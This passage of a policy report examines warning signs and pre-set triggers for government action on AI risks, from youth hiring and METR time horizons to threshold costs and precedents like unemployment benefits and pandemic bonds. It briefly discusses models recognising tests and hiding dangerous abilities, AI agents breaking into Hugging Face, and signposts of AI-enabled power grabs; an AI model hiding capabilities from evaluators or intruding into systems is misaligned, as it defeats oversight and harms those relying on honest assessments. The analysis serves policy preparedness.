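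A more reassuring study from Statistics Canada, which Head Topics reported in November 2026, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Canadian employers also hired fewer young people for jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a weak market for young workers generally. All three studies found that AI has not caused widespread job losses so far, but they differ on how much of the decline in youth hiring is linked to AI.

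Total youth unemployment would be a poor sign of AI's effects because a recession, higher interest rates or a large graduating class can also raise it. These affect both exposed and less exposed occupations, so the gap between the two excludes much of their influence and responds more specifically to AI.

Overall unemployment also reacts late. A company with 1,000 employees might normally lose 100 a year and hire 100. If it halves its hiring, it still has 950 employees a year later and has dismissed nobody. If only 60 people leave because other jobs are scarce, it has 990, a fall of just 1%. Some of the graduates it would have hired return to university or stop looking for work, and official unemployment figures don't include them.

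Hiring figures should therefore change first. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog, describes a March 2026 study by Anthropic that found no significant difference in unemployment between workers exposed to AI and those who were not. But people aged 22 to 25 were 14% less likely to find jobs in exposed occupations, a result that was only marginally significant. Online job advertisements might change even earlier, but they may be a less reliable sign, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that AI can lead employers to post more jobs that they are less serious about filling.

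How much should a 19% gap worry a government? Mass displacement would probably start with young people in exposed jobs. But the same gap could appear if employers simply reorganised junior work and most of those affected found other careers. If the gap is, say, twice as likely in the first case as in the second, it is too weak to justify costly action by itself. Several later changes would be much more informative:

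- a gap of similar size among experienced workers
- a rise in dismissals in exposed occupations
- falling pay for people who keep their jobs
- declining employment in occupations where AI now assists workers

None of these has yet appeared in the American payroll data, and all would probably come before a large rise in national unemployment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen say in *No Widespread Displacement* (2026) that their public dashboard will update the main results every month, which is often enough to be useful. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the effect was growing by roughly half a percentage point a month, but the rise from 15% to 19% over eleven months averages just over a third of a point a month. A labour ministry would need to choose one definition before using the series.

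### Signs that power is concentrating

There is much less evidence about which signs would come before someone used AI to seize power. Nobody has yet seized a country with AI, so researchers have no past cases to learn from and have to reason from the routes to power that Davidson and colleagues describe.

| Signpost | Why it could warn of a power grab | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One company's or state's share of AI computing power | Rivals may become unable to check the leader | The leader has better products or invested earlier |
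| Gap between a company's internal and public models | Insiders may have abilities that nobody else can match or audit | The company is testing the model carefully before release |
| Government use of AI in policing, the army and administration | Leaders may need fewer people who could refuse an order | Public services are becoming more efficient |

Computing power is the easiest of these to observe, because data centres are large and use a lot of electricity. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power among the more robust signals of AI progress. But those trends measure how much computing power exists, while a warning about concentrated power depends on who can use it. Ownership doesn't always show this, because a company might rent most of its data centre to competitors, or own little computing power and control a lot through contracts. A sudden rise in one organisation's share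 would be more worrying than a high share that had been stable for years.

The gap between internal and public models is a more direct sign of the danger, but it is harder to observe. Officials could measure it in months or as a difference in test scores if companies told them what their internal models could do. But a company that delays a release for extra safety tests widens the gap just as much as one that hoards its best model. Officials can tell these cases apart only by asking who has access in the meantime. A company waiting for approval to release a model would probably let outside testers and legislators use it, while a plotter would keep them out.

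Government use of AI leaves traces in budgets and contracts, though governments classify many of the most important ones. The public learned what terms the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic because the company refused them and the dispute went to court. If a supplier had quietly agreed to similar terms, there would have been no dispute to reveal them. A lack of public disputes is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

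The second question in the conditional-trees table describes a more definite sign. McCaslin and colleagues count the answer as yes if, by 2030, AI systems in any country do something such as preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or freezing assets that affect at least 1% of the population for over a year. Officials could hardly dispute such an event, and it would have few harmless explanations. But citizens in that country might already be unable to respond, so the warning would mainly help people elsewhere.

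The evidence is too poor to tell whether any of these signs is twice or ten times as likely to appear before a real power grab as at other times. A government can still collect the figures and demand an explanation when one changes suddenly, but it should not substitute them for limits that apply from the start.

### Matching the sign to the policy

In their April 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to base security policy on what AI can demonstrably do, and labour policy on what has happened to jobs and wages. A model that can help design dangerous pathogens is a threat as soon as it exists, because someone could steal or misuse it before the developer sells it. Officials therefore need access before release, and should plan for the shorter plausible timelines. They also have to consider practical obstacles, since a model may write good instructions for an attack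 that few people have the equipment or skill to carry out.

Labour policy can usually wait for observed effects because an AI capability may take years to change employment, as employers have to redesign work, satisfy regulators and persuade customers. A government that paid displacement benefits whenever a model passed an accounting exam would spend heavily on people who still had jobs. Payroll figures show who has lost work and where.

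But Sarma and colleagues warn that this approach assumes disruption takes years. If AI rapidly automated many kinds of office work, people might lose their jobs too suddenly for retraining to help, and comparable new jobs might not appear in time. A government that had waited for payroll figures to show the losses before building a payment system would then have no way to send people money.

It can avoid this by using the two kinds of sign for separate decisions. It can begin the slow and fairly cheap work, such as replacing old benefit software and drafting laws, when there is evidence of capability, and begin the payments once it observes job losses. METR's trend shows most clearly why the slow work needs an early start. If a state takes two years to replace its benefit system and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, AI systems at the end will handle tasks about a hundred times as long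 as AI systems could at the start.

This advice is a reasoned proposal that nobody has tested on a real case. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and researchers directed and checked the work. The division between security and labour still makes sense, because it follows from when each harm occurs. Concentration of power doesn't fit neatly into either category, because its effects may become visible only when it is too late to resist them.

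### When the measurements fail

AI companies hold much of the most informative data, and they have reasons to keep it private. Anthropic gave METR unusual access to study how much AI was speeding up its research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, especially for anyone who fears a race, but it means outsiders can't check the report's conclusion.

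Naam wants Anthropic to publish as much as OpenAI does. But a company that publishes alone may help its competitors or attract regulation that they avoid. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies agree on common measures of automated research, in a format they could later share securely with governments. Winter and Bullock want companies to have a duty to report confidentially, which would also let officials compare them.

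Independent tests can also be less independent than they look. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, and had access to most of its problems and answers. The mathematicians who contributed problems did not know this until the day OpenAI announced a new model's results. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in a public ranking was specially adjusted and differed substantially from the one it released. Officials who rely on such scores need to know who paid for the test and which version of the model was tested.

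Models may also show less ability in a test than they have. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly recognise tests. This is especially serious for a signpost, because a model that hides a dangerous ability produces a reassuring result. An alarm that is missed, late or ignored can cancel the value of preparing. Testers should therefore look for other evidence, such as records of how a model behaves in ordinary use, and treat a low score as weaker evidence than a high one.

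Indicators can also become less reliable once people have a reason to influence them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Companies already train models to do well on popular tests, and some models have probably seen the questions in advance. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed an answer option from MMLU questions and GPT-4 correctly guessed the missing option 57% of the time.

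Companies now want high test scores because customers and investors notice them, but if a high score triggered restrictions, a company would have reason to aim just below the threshold. It could leave its best tools out of the test, release the model in several weaker parts, or classify automated research as human-supervised. Similarly, if a tax depended on how many workers employers had replaced in exposed occupations, they could change job titles to lower the count.

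Governments can make test scores harder to manipulate by using secret questions and replacing them often. They can also combine signposts that different people control. A developer may be able to hold down its own test score, but it would have much more trouble changing the payroll records of thousands of other companies. The signposts also need to measure different things, because three based on the same coding tasks could all be wrong for the same reason.

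## Where to set the threshold

After choosing its signposts, a government still has to decide what level each must reach before it acts. A lower threshold catches more real dangers but also launches more expensive programmes against dangers that never come. A poor signpost can miss many real dangers and still raise many false alarms. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes software that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software missed two-thirds of cases and still overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Changing its threshold would have reduced one kind of error but increased the other.

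### False alarms and missed disasters

In the invented example of a $1,000 billion disaster, a prepared government that responds to a false alarm wastes $50 billion. If it misses a real disaster, it forgoes $450 billion, which is the $500 billion of damage it could have averted minus the cost of the programme. One miss is therefore as bad as nine false alarms, but at the advisers' estimate of a 2% chance of disaster, there are 49 chances for a false alarm for every chance of a miss. On average, one more percentage point of false alarms costs $490 million, while one more point of detection gains only $90 million. Lowering the threshold pays only if it adds at least 5.4 points of detection for each added point of false alarms.

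The table compares three possible thresholds for the same signpost. The middle row is the one used so far.

| Threshold | Real disasters detected | False-alarm rate | Average gain before preparation costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 2% | +$3.5bn |
| Middle | 80% | 10% | +$2.3bn |
| Low | 95% | 30% | −$6.2bn |

The high threshold does best, even though it misses half of all disasters. The middle one leaves little room for error, because the $1 billion of preparation stops paying for itself once the false-alarm rate passes about 12.7%. An adviser who thought the disaster 10% likely would choose the middle threshold, because a one-percentage-point rise in detection would then matter as much as a one-point fall in false alarms. Two officials who trust the same signpost can therefore choose different thresholds if they disagree about how likely the disaster is.

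Requiring a second signal before launching the programme is often better than moving the threshold. Suppose the second signpost is as good as the first and independent of it. Both would fire in 64% of cases where a disaster is coming and in 1% of cases where it isn't. Among 1,000 governments, false alarms would fall from 98 to about 10, while missed disasters would rise from 4 to about 7. The average gain would rise from $2.3 billion to about $5.3 billion before preparation costs. Requiring a third signal would lower the gain to $4.6 billion, because the government would miss nearly half of all disasters. Acting when at least two of the three signposts fire would raise it to $6.7 billion.

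These gains depend on the two signposts being wrong in different cases. If the second always gave the same signal as the first, the gain would stay at $2.3 billion. The calculation also assumes that the programme would avert just as much damage if the government waited for the second signal. If waiting reduced the share of damage averted from half to less than about 27%, the government would do better to act on the first signal alone.

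### Counting back from the danger

Lead time is the total time needed to measure the signpost, decide what to do, and carry out the decision. If a government needs two months to test a new model and confirm the result, four months to reach a decision, and six months to put it into effect, its lead time is twelve months.

Suppose also that the response has to be in place when AI models can complete 160-hour software tasks, about four weeks of full-time work, half the time. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, this time horizon grows about tenfold in a year, so the government has to start when it is only a tenth of the dangerous level:

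threshold = dangerous level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time) = 160 ÷ 2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 16 hours.

Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026, so the best public models have already passed that level. The trend goes from 27 hours to 160 in about nine months, so a government that started in November 2026 would finish roughly three months late.

The table shows how the threshold changes with the lead time. Its last column uses a doubling time of seven months, METR's earlier estimate.

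| Lead time | Threshold if horizons double every 3.6 months | Threshold if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 90 hours | 119 hours |
| 6 months | 50 hours | 88 hours |
| 12 months | 16 hours | 49 hours |
| 24 months | 1.6 hours | 15 hours |

If legislators approved the measure in advance, they would save the four months of deciding, which would cut the lead time to eight months and raise the threshold to 34 hours. The trend would reach that level about five weeks after the November measurement, so the government could still act in time despite its late start.

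All these dates extrapolate a trend that may not continue. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet. If the doubling time returned to seven months, the government would have 18 months instead of nine.

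The starting point is uncertain as well. ErnestScribbler calculated that the horizons could be 2.3 times too long or too short, which would leave five to fourteen months. Companies' internal models may be ahead of public ones, and if they are three months ahead, only six months remain. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives horizons for success 80% of the time, which are shorter. If the danger requires that much reliability, it will come later.

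A single new reading can mislead officials in either direction. In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, after a reading of 12 hours, she was convinced that her forecast was much too low. In November METR reported 27 hours. Her first estimate now looks fairly good, though the comparison is rough because METR's November figure came from a harder set of tasks.

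A threshold can also go out of date even when nothing seems to change. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an agreement in which the country with the most advanced AI pauses development and must be able to detect cheating and restart before its rival catches up. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, even if both sides comply. A rival that would need 12 months to catch up at the start would need only 8.6 months a year later and 5.7 months after two years. A country that takes nine months to respond is therefore safe when it signs the agreement but not a year later. The paper recommends a response standard that tightens with time, an earlier restart, or extra safeguards. A domestic law could similarly set its threshold by formula, and officials could recalculate the number every few months.

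### Risk or capability?

The 160 hours in the example is arbitrary, because nobody knows at what horizon models become dangerous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three quantities a threshold could use.

- **Computing power used in training:** companies can measure it easily and forecast it before training starts, but it is a poor guide to danger. Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models for closer inspection, as the EU's AI Act does at 10^25 operations.
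- **Capability:** what a model can do is a better guide, and testers can measure it fairly well. They would make this the main trigger for safeguards.
- **Risk:** the likelihood and severity of harm are what people ultimately care about, but estimates for AI are still unreliable.

Other industries already use risk thresholds. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should be no more likely than one in a billion per flight-hour. The 10% break-even probability in the invented example is a risk threshold too, but an aircraft engineer has far better data than an official judging whether an AI disaster is 9% or 11% likely. A company that can release its product only if the estimated risk is low also has a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each step of an attack, so that none of them can easily sway the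 overall estimate.

They recommend that officials or companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capability would push the risk above that level, and use that capability as the trigger. If officials or companies skip the first step, they could easily be much stricter about one danger than another. The risk estimate should still be only one consideration in setting the capability threshold.

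In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to make this translation for cyberattacks. They multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm from each success, then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success does $100 million of damage, for a total of $1 billion. If AI doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the total becomes $6 billion, so AI has added $5 billion. If restricting the model to vetted customers cuts the added harm to a tenth, AI adds $500 million instead. A threshold based on capability alone would treat the two releases the same, because the model's capability is the same in both.

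The method is more convincing than the numbers available for it. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (plausibly $100 billion to $1 trillion), and most of their other inputs are illustrative assumptions. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a number.

Companies define their own thresholds in different ways. In the policies that Anterola and colleagues compared, Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on "additional expected harm at severe scale", while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 has no cyber threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sensibly recommends wording thresholds so that different evaluators with the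 same resources would reach the same verdict. The phrase "severe scale" would probably fail that test. Mengesha and colleagues warn that disputes over where a threshold lies, or whether someone has crossed it, can block joint action, as they have in climate negotiations.

For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose watching the pace of progress. Officials would choose a measure of progress, establish its normal trend, and check whether a new model breaks that trend. They would not need to predict a particular harm, but it may still be unclear whether the trend has broken. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that one index of Anthropic's progress had sped up 1.9-fold. METR's broader estimate had a wide range, so if the threshold were a doubling of the pace, officials could not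 tell whether Anthropic had crossed it.

Limits in other industries vary too widely to settle how strict to be. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report limits from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. Some regulators are especially strict about large accidents. The Dutch nuclear rule requires an accident with ten times as many deaths to be a hundred times less likely. A similar rule would make sense for irreversible AI disasters.

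### Tiers, first steps and switching off

With a single threshold, a government has to choose between doing nothing and doing everything. Many industries use two. Britain's nuclear regulator considers the risk from a plant unacceptable if a member of the public has more than a one in 10,000 chance of being killed by it each year, and broadly acceptable if the chance is below one in a million. Between the two, operators must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Critics say this middle standard is vague and can stifle innovation.

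A government could use tiers for AI as well, with stronger evidence required for each more expensive response. One possible arrangement is:

| Evidence | Response | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| One signpost reaches its threshold | Test the newest models, require weekly reports from developers, put crisis staff on call | After 90 days without a second signal |
| A second, independent signpost does too | Launch the costly programme in stages | When a monthly review finds the danger no longer likely enough |
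| Serious harm has begun | Use emergency powers | On a fixed date, unless legislators renew them |

The first tier is worth most when it keeps delay from weakening the programme. If waiting for a second signal halved the programme's effect, the two-signal rule would gain only $2.1 billion, slightly less than acting on the first signal alone. But if the government spent $2 billion at the first signal to recruit staff and order equipment with long delivery times, and this preserved the programme's full effect, the average gain would rise to $5.0 billion. This first step would be worth up to about $26 billion each time the government took it.

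Using tiers also addresses part of the objection to automatic triggers. Sarma and colleagues are wary of "trip wires" because experts dispute what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. Those are good reasons to have people, not an automatic trigger, decide on the $50 billion programme. They matter much less for extra tests and reports, which can start automatically because they cost little if the alarm is false.

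Officials need a rule for ending a response as well as for starting it. Unemployment usually falls again after a recession, so a benefit extension can end automatically. To prevent payments from stopping and starting every month, legislators could begin them at 5.5% unemployment and end them only after three months below 5%. A response triggered by AI capability can't end the same way, because AI models as a group don't become less capable. The rule for ending it has to depend on something else, such as proof that new safeguards work or the absence of a second signal by a fixed date.

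A good rule for stopping can be worth as much as a second signal. If the programme spends its $50 billion evenly over ten months and officials can recognise a false alarm after four months, they waste $20 billion instead of $50 billion. The average gain then rises from $2.3 billion to $5.2 billion, and officials miss no more disasters than before. But officials who stop too readily may abandon the response to a real disaster, so the evidence for stopping should be about as strong as the evidence for starting.

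### How much warning will there be?

Triggers are useful only if the warning precedes the harm by at least the lead time. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give reasons to expect a fairly long warning. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents had produced.

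Naam's comparison with real work supports them. If horizons inside OpenAI are 33 times shorter than the extrapolated ones, they are about five doublings behind, or 18 months at METR's pace. The delay could be longer, because Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted.

Other researchers expect AI that automates AI research to compress years of progress into months or weeks. This could happen inside a company before the public sees any effect. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away. He stresses that METR observed no bottleneck to further acceleration at Anthropic. But EconoTimes reports that METR had no decisive evidence of what caused the acceleration so far. Sarma and colleagues describe an intermediate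 view, in which AI speeds up research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, and outsiders can observe each stage.

Organisations change slowly, which is a good reason to expect warning of mass unemployment, because employers have to adopt AI before it can replace their staff. This slowness offers much less protection against attacks. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need any organisation to change how it worked. Hospitals, power companies and ministries have to change to defend themselves, so their slowness may lengthen the lead time for defences more than it lengthens the warning.

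If Kapoor and colleagues are right, governments can base labour thresholds on observed effects and set them high enough to keep false alarms rare. Kapoor and colleagues still want to strengthen resilience now, before those effects appear, and call it the most neglected defence against AI's risks. If progress is fast but visible, capability thresholds can work as long as officials set them early enough to leave time to act before the danger arrives.

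If self-improvement takes only months or weeks, public signposts will probably appear too late. Thresholds would have to use companies' internal figures, which companies would have to report immediately, and governments would need to be able to act within days or weeks. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) recommends keeping emergency plans ready for several scenarios and using AI safely to speed up government work.

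*The Closing Window* (2026) advises policymakers to act before any trigger is met, to keep the option of restraining AI development, because clearer signals may come too late. Nobody knows how widely AI hardware can spread before governments lose that option, and nobody can tell before training a model what it will be able to do. Nor can anyone yet measure whether a system could drive catastrophically dangerous AI development on its own.

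However, a short warning justifies costly action without a trigger only if the disaster is also fairly likely. If no warning is possible, a prepared government has to choose between launching the $50 billion programme now and never launching it. If the chance of disaster is 2%, launching now loses $40 billion on average. An adviser who puts the chance at 15% would expect a gain of $25 billion.

Cheap measures that keep options open are justified at a much lower probability. If one costs $1 billion and would avert a tenth of the damage, it breaks even at 1%, so it is worth buying at the advisers' estimate even if no signpost ever appears. But governments can wait for a signpost before ordering tests of a new model, if testers can begin within a week.

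## How pre-set triggers have worked in other fields

Governments and aid agencies have long used pre-set triggers to pay unemployed people, finance the response to epidemics, help families before a flood and decide how much capital banks must hold. These cases are the best available evidence on whether a rule written in advance produces a response in time.

### Extended unemployment benefits

Most American states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. The Extended Benefits programme adds 13 or 20 weeks when a state's unemployment meets certain tests. *Unemployment Insurance and Macroeconomic Stabilization* (Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese, 2019) lists these tests, which use the insured and total unemployment rates. The insured rate is the number of people drawing regular benefits as a share of the jobs that the insurance covers. The total rate is the ordinary unemployment rate, which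 also counts unemployed people who get no benefits.

| Extra weeks | Level of unemployment | Comparison with the same period in the last two years | Must states use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Insured rate of at least 5% | At least 120% of the average | Yes |
| 13 | Insured rate of at least 6% | None | No |
| 13 | Total rate of at least 6.5% | At least 110% of the lowest | No |
| 7 more | Total rate of at least 8% | At least 110% of the lowest | No |

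The compulsory test is hard to meet because few unemployed people draw regular benefits (only 28% in 2018). The national insured rate peaked at 3.3% in the 1990–91 recession and 3.0% in the 2001 recession. The total-rate tests are easier to meet, but states normally pay half the cost of the extra weeks, so most have chosen not to use them. No more than 11 states had adopted them at any time except 2009–13, when the federal government paid the full cost. Two states with the same unemployment rate could therefore differ in whether they offered the extra weeks.

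Even the 6.5% test can be slow. Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber point out in *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration* that national unemployment did not pass 6.5% until October 2008, ten months into the Great Recession. Congress had already started emergency payments that July.

The programme can also stop too early. If a state's unemployment rate stays at 9% for three years, it is no longer 10% above its earlier level, so the state fails the test even though unemployment has not fallen. The insured rate causes a similar problem because it leaves out people who have moved from regular benefits to an extension. In a state with a million insured jobs and 60,000 people claiming regular benefits, the insured rate is 6%. If 20,000 of those people use up their regular benefits and move to the extension, the rate falls to 4% and the extension ends. *Why Extended UI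 Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely for Workers* reports that payments stopped early in 33 states for this reason.

Congress has passed extra extensions of unemployment benefits five times in the past 40 years, adding between 6 and 53 weeks. After the Great Recession, people in the worst-hit states could draw benefits for a record 99 weeks. In 2020 Congress also raised weekly payments and covered independent workers. *Lessons Learned from Expanded Unemployment Insurance during COVID-19* (Ganong, Greig and colleagues, 2022) calls this the largest expansion of federal unemployment benefits in US history.

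Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber simulated 18 automatic designs for unemployment benefits over the years 2001 to 2015. One, with the same four steps as the Senate Democrats' bill of 2025, would have covered about as many long-term unemployed people as Congress did, at about the same cost, but Congress's payments went out when jobs were scarcer on average. This is surprising because economists usually expect automatic rules to do better than politicians who act late, and the emergency programmes of 1991 and 2002 began after the recessions had ended. But jobs usually recover later than output, so a programme that starts after a recession ends can still reach people when work is hardest to find.

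The simulation leaves out the harm from uncertainty. Emergency benefits lapsed seven times between 2002 and 2012 and again at the start of 2021. In January 2014 the maximum extension fell from 67 weeks to none. In MIT's *Economists weigh a new approach to unemployment insurance*, Gruber says Congress often waits until a week or two after benefits expire to extend them. An automatic rule would spare families that wait. It would also protect them if a future Congress did nothing, which is a real possibility for job losses of a kind politicians have never seen.

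The main political objection is cost. The American Enterprise Institute (2022), a conservative think tank, examined one proposal for automatic benefits and found that it would have greatly increased spending in the previous two recessions. That proposal raised the amount of benefits as well as their duration, while the simulation changed only the duration. Automatically adding weeks of benefits in steps probably costs little more than Congress would spend anyway, but automatically raising weekly payments could cost much more. Official budget estimates make both look expensive because they compare a bill with current law, and so assume that Congress would otherwise never pass another extension.

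Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese propose five reforms. The federal government would pay the full cost of the extra weeks, so states would have no financial reason to refuse them. Congress would remove the comparison with earlier years, add further extensions at 9% and 10% unemployment, and raise every recipient's benefit by $50 a week while the programme is active. States would also let more people qualify for regular benefits. In a simulated recession like that of 2007–09, the annual cost would be $17.6 billion for the $50 increase, $7.7 billion for removing the comparison, and $3.1 billion for the new extensions.

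The $50 increase would help much sooner than the extra weeks. Even at the peak of that simulated recession, two-thirds of unemployed people have been out of work for less than 26 weeks, so an extension does not help them yet. A government that wants to respond quickly to mass layoffs therefore needs a trigger that raises payments from the start as well as extending them.

### The Sahm rule

In 2019, the economist Claudia Sahm designed a rule for starting stimulus payments at the beginning of a recession. The rule is met when the three-month average of the national unemployment rate is at least half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous twelve months. This can happen long before unemployment reaches 6.5%.

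In the simulation by Chodorow-Reich and colleagues, state unemployment never fell in the six months after the national rule was met, and in about half the cases it rose by at least another percentage point. Applying the same rule to each state's own figures produced many false alarms, partly because early state estimates are unreliable. But adding the national rule to a tiered benefit schedule never improved the targeting of payments, because more of the money went out while jobs were still fairly easy to find.

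Unemployment rose to 4.3% in July 2024, which met the rule again, but no recession followed that year. Unemployment had risen partly because more people, including recent immigrants, were looking for work, and Sahm doubted at the time that a recession had begun. The Senate Democrats' bill uses the same half-point test, so it would have given unemployed people nationwide 13 extra weeks of benefits. That would have been a tolerable mistake, but a government that had tied a $50 billion emergency programme to the rule would have wasted most of the money.

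### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

After the Ebola epidemic of 2014, the World Bank set up a fund to send money quickly to the poorest countries in an outbreak. Part of it was insurance. Investors bought bonds in 2017 that paid high interest, and agreed to lose some or all of their money if an epidemic met certain conditions. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) gives the conditions for a coronavirus:

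- at least 250 cases, of which laboratories had confirmed more than 20%
- at least 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the Bank
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- at least twelve weeks since the outbreak began
- exponential growth in cases in the eligible countries, as calculated by an outside company

The company's first report, on 9 April 2020, found that the outbreak did not meet the conditions, according to Euromoney's *Pandemic bond trigger failure shows flaws of relying on reporting*. A week later, when the world had more than 2 million known cases, ImpactAlpha's *Amid wave of COVID relief bonds, the World Bank’s pandemic bond* reported that only the growth test was still in doubt. The company's report of 16 April found that growth had been fast enough since 31 March. The fund received its first insurance money on 24 April and allocated $195.84 million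 to 64 countries three days later. It finished transferring the money on 30 September.

The sum was small as well as late. The insurance covered up to $425 million, but most of the larger class of bonds and related contracts was reserved for influenza. A coronavirus could claim only 16.67% of that class's $275 million, plus the other class's $150 million:

0.1667 × $275 million + $150 million ≈ $195.84 million.

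That is about $3 million per country. Former US Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers called the approach "a dumb idea" in an email quoted by Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (2020).

The Bank replies that the conditions were met early, when the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases, or 0.62% of the world's total. But countries that can test few people report few cases, so the low count may partly reflect the weakness Euromoney criticised in the trigger. The Bank also dates the trigger to 31 March, more than three weeks before any money arrived.

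The price is easier to defend, since donor countries paid $107.2 million in premiums and the insurance paid out almost twice that. Meenan makes a similar point in *The future of pandemic financing* about the total public money in the facility. But one payout isn't enough to show that the price was fair. If the pandemic had come a year later, the donors' premiums could have funded only interest payments to investors.

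GlobalCapital's *World Bank pandemic bond should be the prototype, not the end* notes that the bonds had already failed to pay out for Ebola in 2019. The disease killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo, but too few in a second country to trigger a payout. A separate cash fund, which a committee could release on request, provided $61.4 million for two Ebola outbreaks in Congo, and the Bank says such money could move within days of approval.

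GlobalCapital still defends insurance of this kind, citing successful bonds for earthquakes in Peru and Mexico. Those bonds probably worked better because instruments record an earthquake's strength and position within minutes, while doctors have to find, test and report each case of a new disease. The World Bank did not renew its pandemic insurance when it expired in July 2020.

### Cash before a flood

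In July 2020 the United Nations World Food Programme sent money to poor families along Bangladesh's Jamuna River before a flood reached its peak. *The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes a trigger with two stages. The first required a forecast, ten days ahead, that the river was more than 50% likely to exceed its one-in-five-year flow for three days running. Forecasts met this condition on 4 July, and staff began telephoning families to check their details. The second required a five-day forecast of water 0.85 metres above the government's danger level. This happened on 11 July, and most of the payments went out three days later.

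The agency sent 4,500 taka, about two weeks' spending on food, to 23,434 households. On average the money came seven days before the water peaked in their area. After the severe flood of 2019, similar aid arrived 100 days after the peak.

Pople and colleagues compared these families with others on the same lists who had received nothing because they lacked an active account with the one mobile payment company the agency used. Of the families without the payment, 29% had gone at least a full day without eating during the flood. Families who received it were 62% less likely to do so, and 23% more likely to move their livestock to safety. Three months later, their children were 5% more likely to have eaten three meals the day before, and respondents' life satisfaction was 18.7% higher, though still very low. After five months those two differences had disappeared, but the adults were eating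 better.

The study did not assign families at random, and those who received money were slightly better educated. The hunger figures also rely on what people remembered five months later. The study can't separate the benefit of acting on a forecast from that of paying quickly, because it has no group that received cash just after the flood. Even so, the evidence strongly favours the trigger over aid that arrives 100 days late.

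The speed took years to achieve. According to Anticipation Hub's *Generating evidence on the impact of WFP's anticipatory cash transfers*, the agency had been developing the scheme with the government and the Red Crescent since 2015. Bangladesh had also invested in river forecasting for decades. Delivery was still the weakest part. More than 16,000 of the 40,000 households the agency had hoped to reach got nothing, although 97% of the families surveyed had access to some kind of digital wallet. Contracts with two or three payment companies would probably have helped more people than a better forecast.

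A trigger of this kind can miss a disaster, as happened in Malawi in 2016. The government had bought drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an agency of the African Union, which used a model and rainfall data to estimate how many people a drought would affect. The estimate was about 20,000, too few for a payment, but the government found that more than 6 million people needed food. The model was based on a slow-ripening maize, but many farmers had switched to a faster variety that needed rain at different times. The agency corrected the model and paid about $8 million, which reached Malawi early in 2017, many months after the harvest had failed.

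### Capital buffers for banks

Banks tend to lend too freely in good years and too little in a crisis. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, regulators created the countercyclical capital buffer, an extra layer of shareholders' money that banks must build up while risks are growing. When a crisis comes, regulators lower the requirement so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending without breaking the rules.

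The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, offers a formula for the size of the buffer. Officials compare a country's total credit, as a percentage of GDP, with its long-run trend. The difference is the credit gap. The buffer starts when the gap reaches 2 percentage points and rises to 2.5% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk, when the gap reaches 10:

buffer = 2.5% × (credit gap − 2) ÷ 8.

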